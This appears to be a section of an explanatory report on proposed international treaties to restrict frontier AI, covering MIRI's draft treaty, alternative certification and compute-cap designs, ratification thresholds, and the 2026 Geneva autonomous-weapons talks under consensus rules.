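Treaty members would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders, and could also cut off their remote access to chips and models. If any state, inside or outside the treaty, tried to build superintelligence, members could use sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and as a last resort sabotage or military strikes.

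Before leaving, a member would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, while a party to the AI convention can leave on about three months' notice without giving anything up.

The treaty needs other countries to join because pausing AI development only in the leading countries would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China paused together, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Taiwan, which usually cannot join treaties as a state, would have to accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it does for nuclear material.

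The chip restrictions give a country such as Chile or Kenya a strong reason to join, but they give the United States and China no reason to start the agreement, since those two would be imposing them. The draft relies on both governments coming to fear extinction more than they fear each other, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist. They propose smaller steps first, such as hotlines, advance notice of large training runs and joint work on verification. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss.

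Enforcement also gets harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a training run at the limit could match one that needed 27 times as much computing when the treaty began. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods, which is probably its most contested feature, and lets officials tighten the limits quickly.

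### Two other designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an earlier, shorter draft that would also limit the computing power developers can use. It draws on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties and is meant to share the benefits of safe systems worldwide.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed a system closer to the Montreal Protocol. A new international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, whose oversight of AI met agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Certification could require both measures. Each new member would then enlarge the market closed to outsiders, so the incentive to join would grow with membership,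 as it does for the cybercrime convention.

An import ban on goods made with AI would be hard to enforce because AI leaves no trace in most goods. Members of the Montreal Protocol faced the same problem in 1993 with goods made using ozone-depleting substances. Chip controls look more practical.

MIRI's draft does not say how many ratifications would bring it into force, although it could not work without the United States and China. Existing treaties offer three models:

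- The nuclear non-proliferation treaty needed the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 40 other states. It took effect in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature.
- The Montreal Protocol's share of world consumption guaranteed that the main users were included without giving any one of them a veto.
- The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs 44 named states. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified, so it has never taken effect.

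A treaty on frontier AI could copy the Montreal rule and require ratification by states that host a set share of the world's AI computing. The United States has so much of it that it could veto the treaty unless the required share were low, and then the treaty could take effect without the country that matters most.

### Whether a few states should go first

Supporters of starting with a small group argue that only the United States and China can stop the leading AI developers, so other countries' signatures matter little until those two agree. A small group can also act quickly. In MIRI's proposed treaty, an Executive Council, initially made up of just those two countries, would set policy and amend the treaty. Supporters can point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union shaped and which now has 191 parties.

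Critics of this approach can also point to the failures of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan refused to join and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, withdrew and built them too. India objected mainly that the treaty let five states keep weapons it denied to everyone else. Four failures among nearly 200 states would be a good record for most treaties, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single failure on superintelligence could be fatal.

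Opponents also object that later members would have no say. Under MIRI's draft, these members could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore the suggestions and change the treaty without their consent. According to MIRI's summary, the Council might never have any members beyond the first two. A country such as Brazil or Indonesia would be accepting foreign inspectors and limits on its own researchers under rules that the United States and China could rewrite.

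The cybercrime and tax treaties suggest that states will accept rules they did not write if the benefits are large enough. But those treaties gave governments information they wanted and left them free to develop technology as they liked. A treaty that closed off frontier AI would need much larger benefits or stronger threats. As a compromise, the United States and China could agree on the limits first, and later members could then get seats on the Council and a vote on amendments. That would bring in some of the states most likely to refuse, but it would also slow decisions.

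For now the dispute is partly hypothetical, because the two governments that would have to go first are recruiting members for competing organisations.

### What consensus did to the autonomous weapons talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, they met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on them.

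More than 100 states wanted a new law on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and refused to accept the word "negotiate" on the last. After an all-night session, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. Experts have two years to draw up the text, which the parties must also agree on by consensus.

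Consensus becomes harder to reach as membership grows. If each government had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, a group of two would fail to agree 2 percent of the time and a group of 128 would fail 72 percent of the time. The AI convention's amendment rule has the same weakness.

In practice, objections to a treaty are not spread randomly among countries. In the Geneva talks on "killer robots", the reluctant countries included those that already have the technology, such as the United States and Russia, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Majority voting would have let the other states write a binding treaty, but it could not have made these two join.

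In the 1990s, states frustrated by the limits of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside it. The ban took effect in 1999 and more than 160 states have joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not. Negotiating by consensus within the convention has occasionally worked better. In 1995 its parties banned blinding lasers before they came into wide use, and all three countries accepted that ban. However, few armies had invested much in those lasers, whereas several are already building autonomous weapons.
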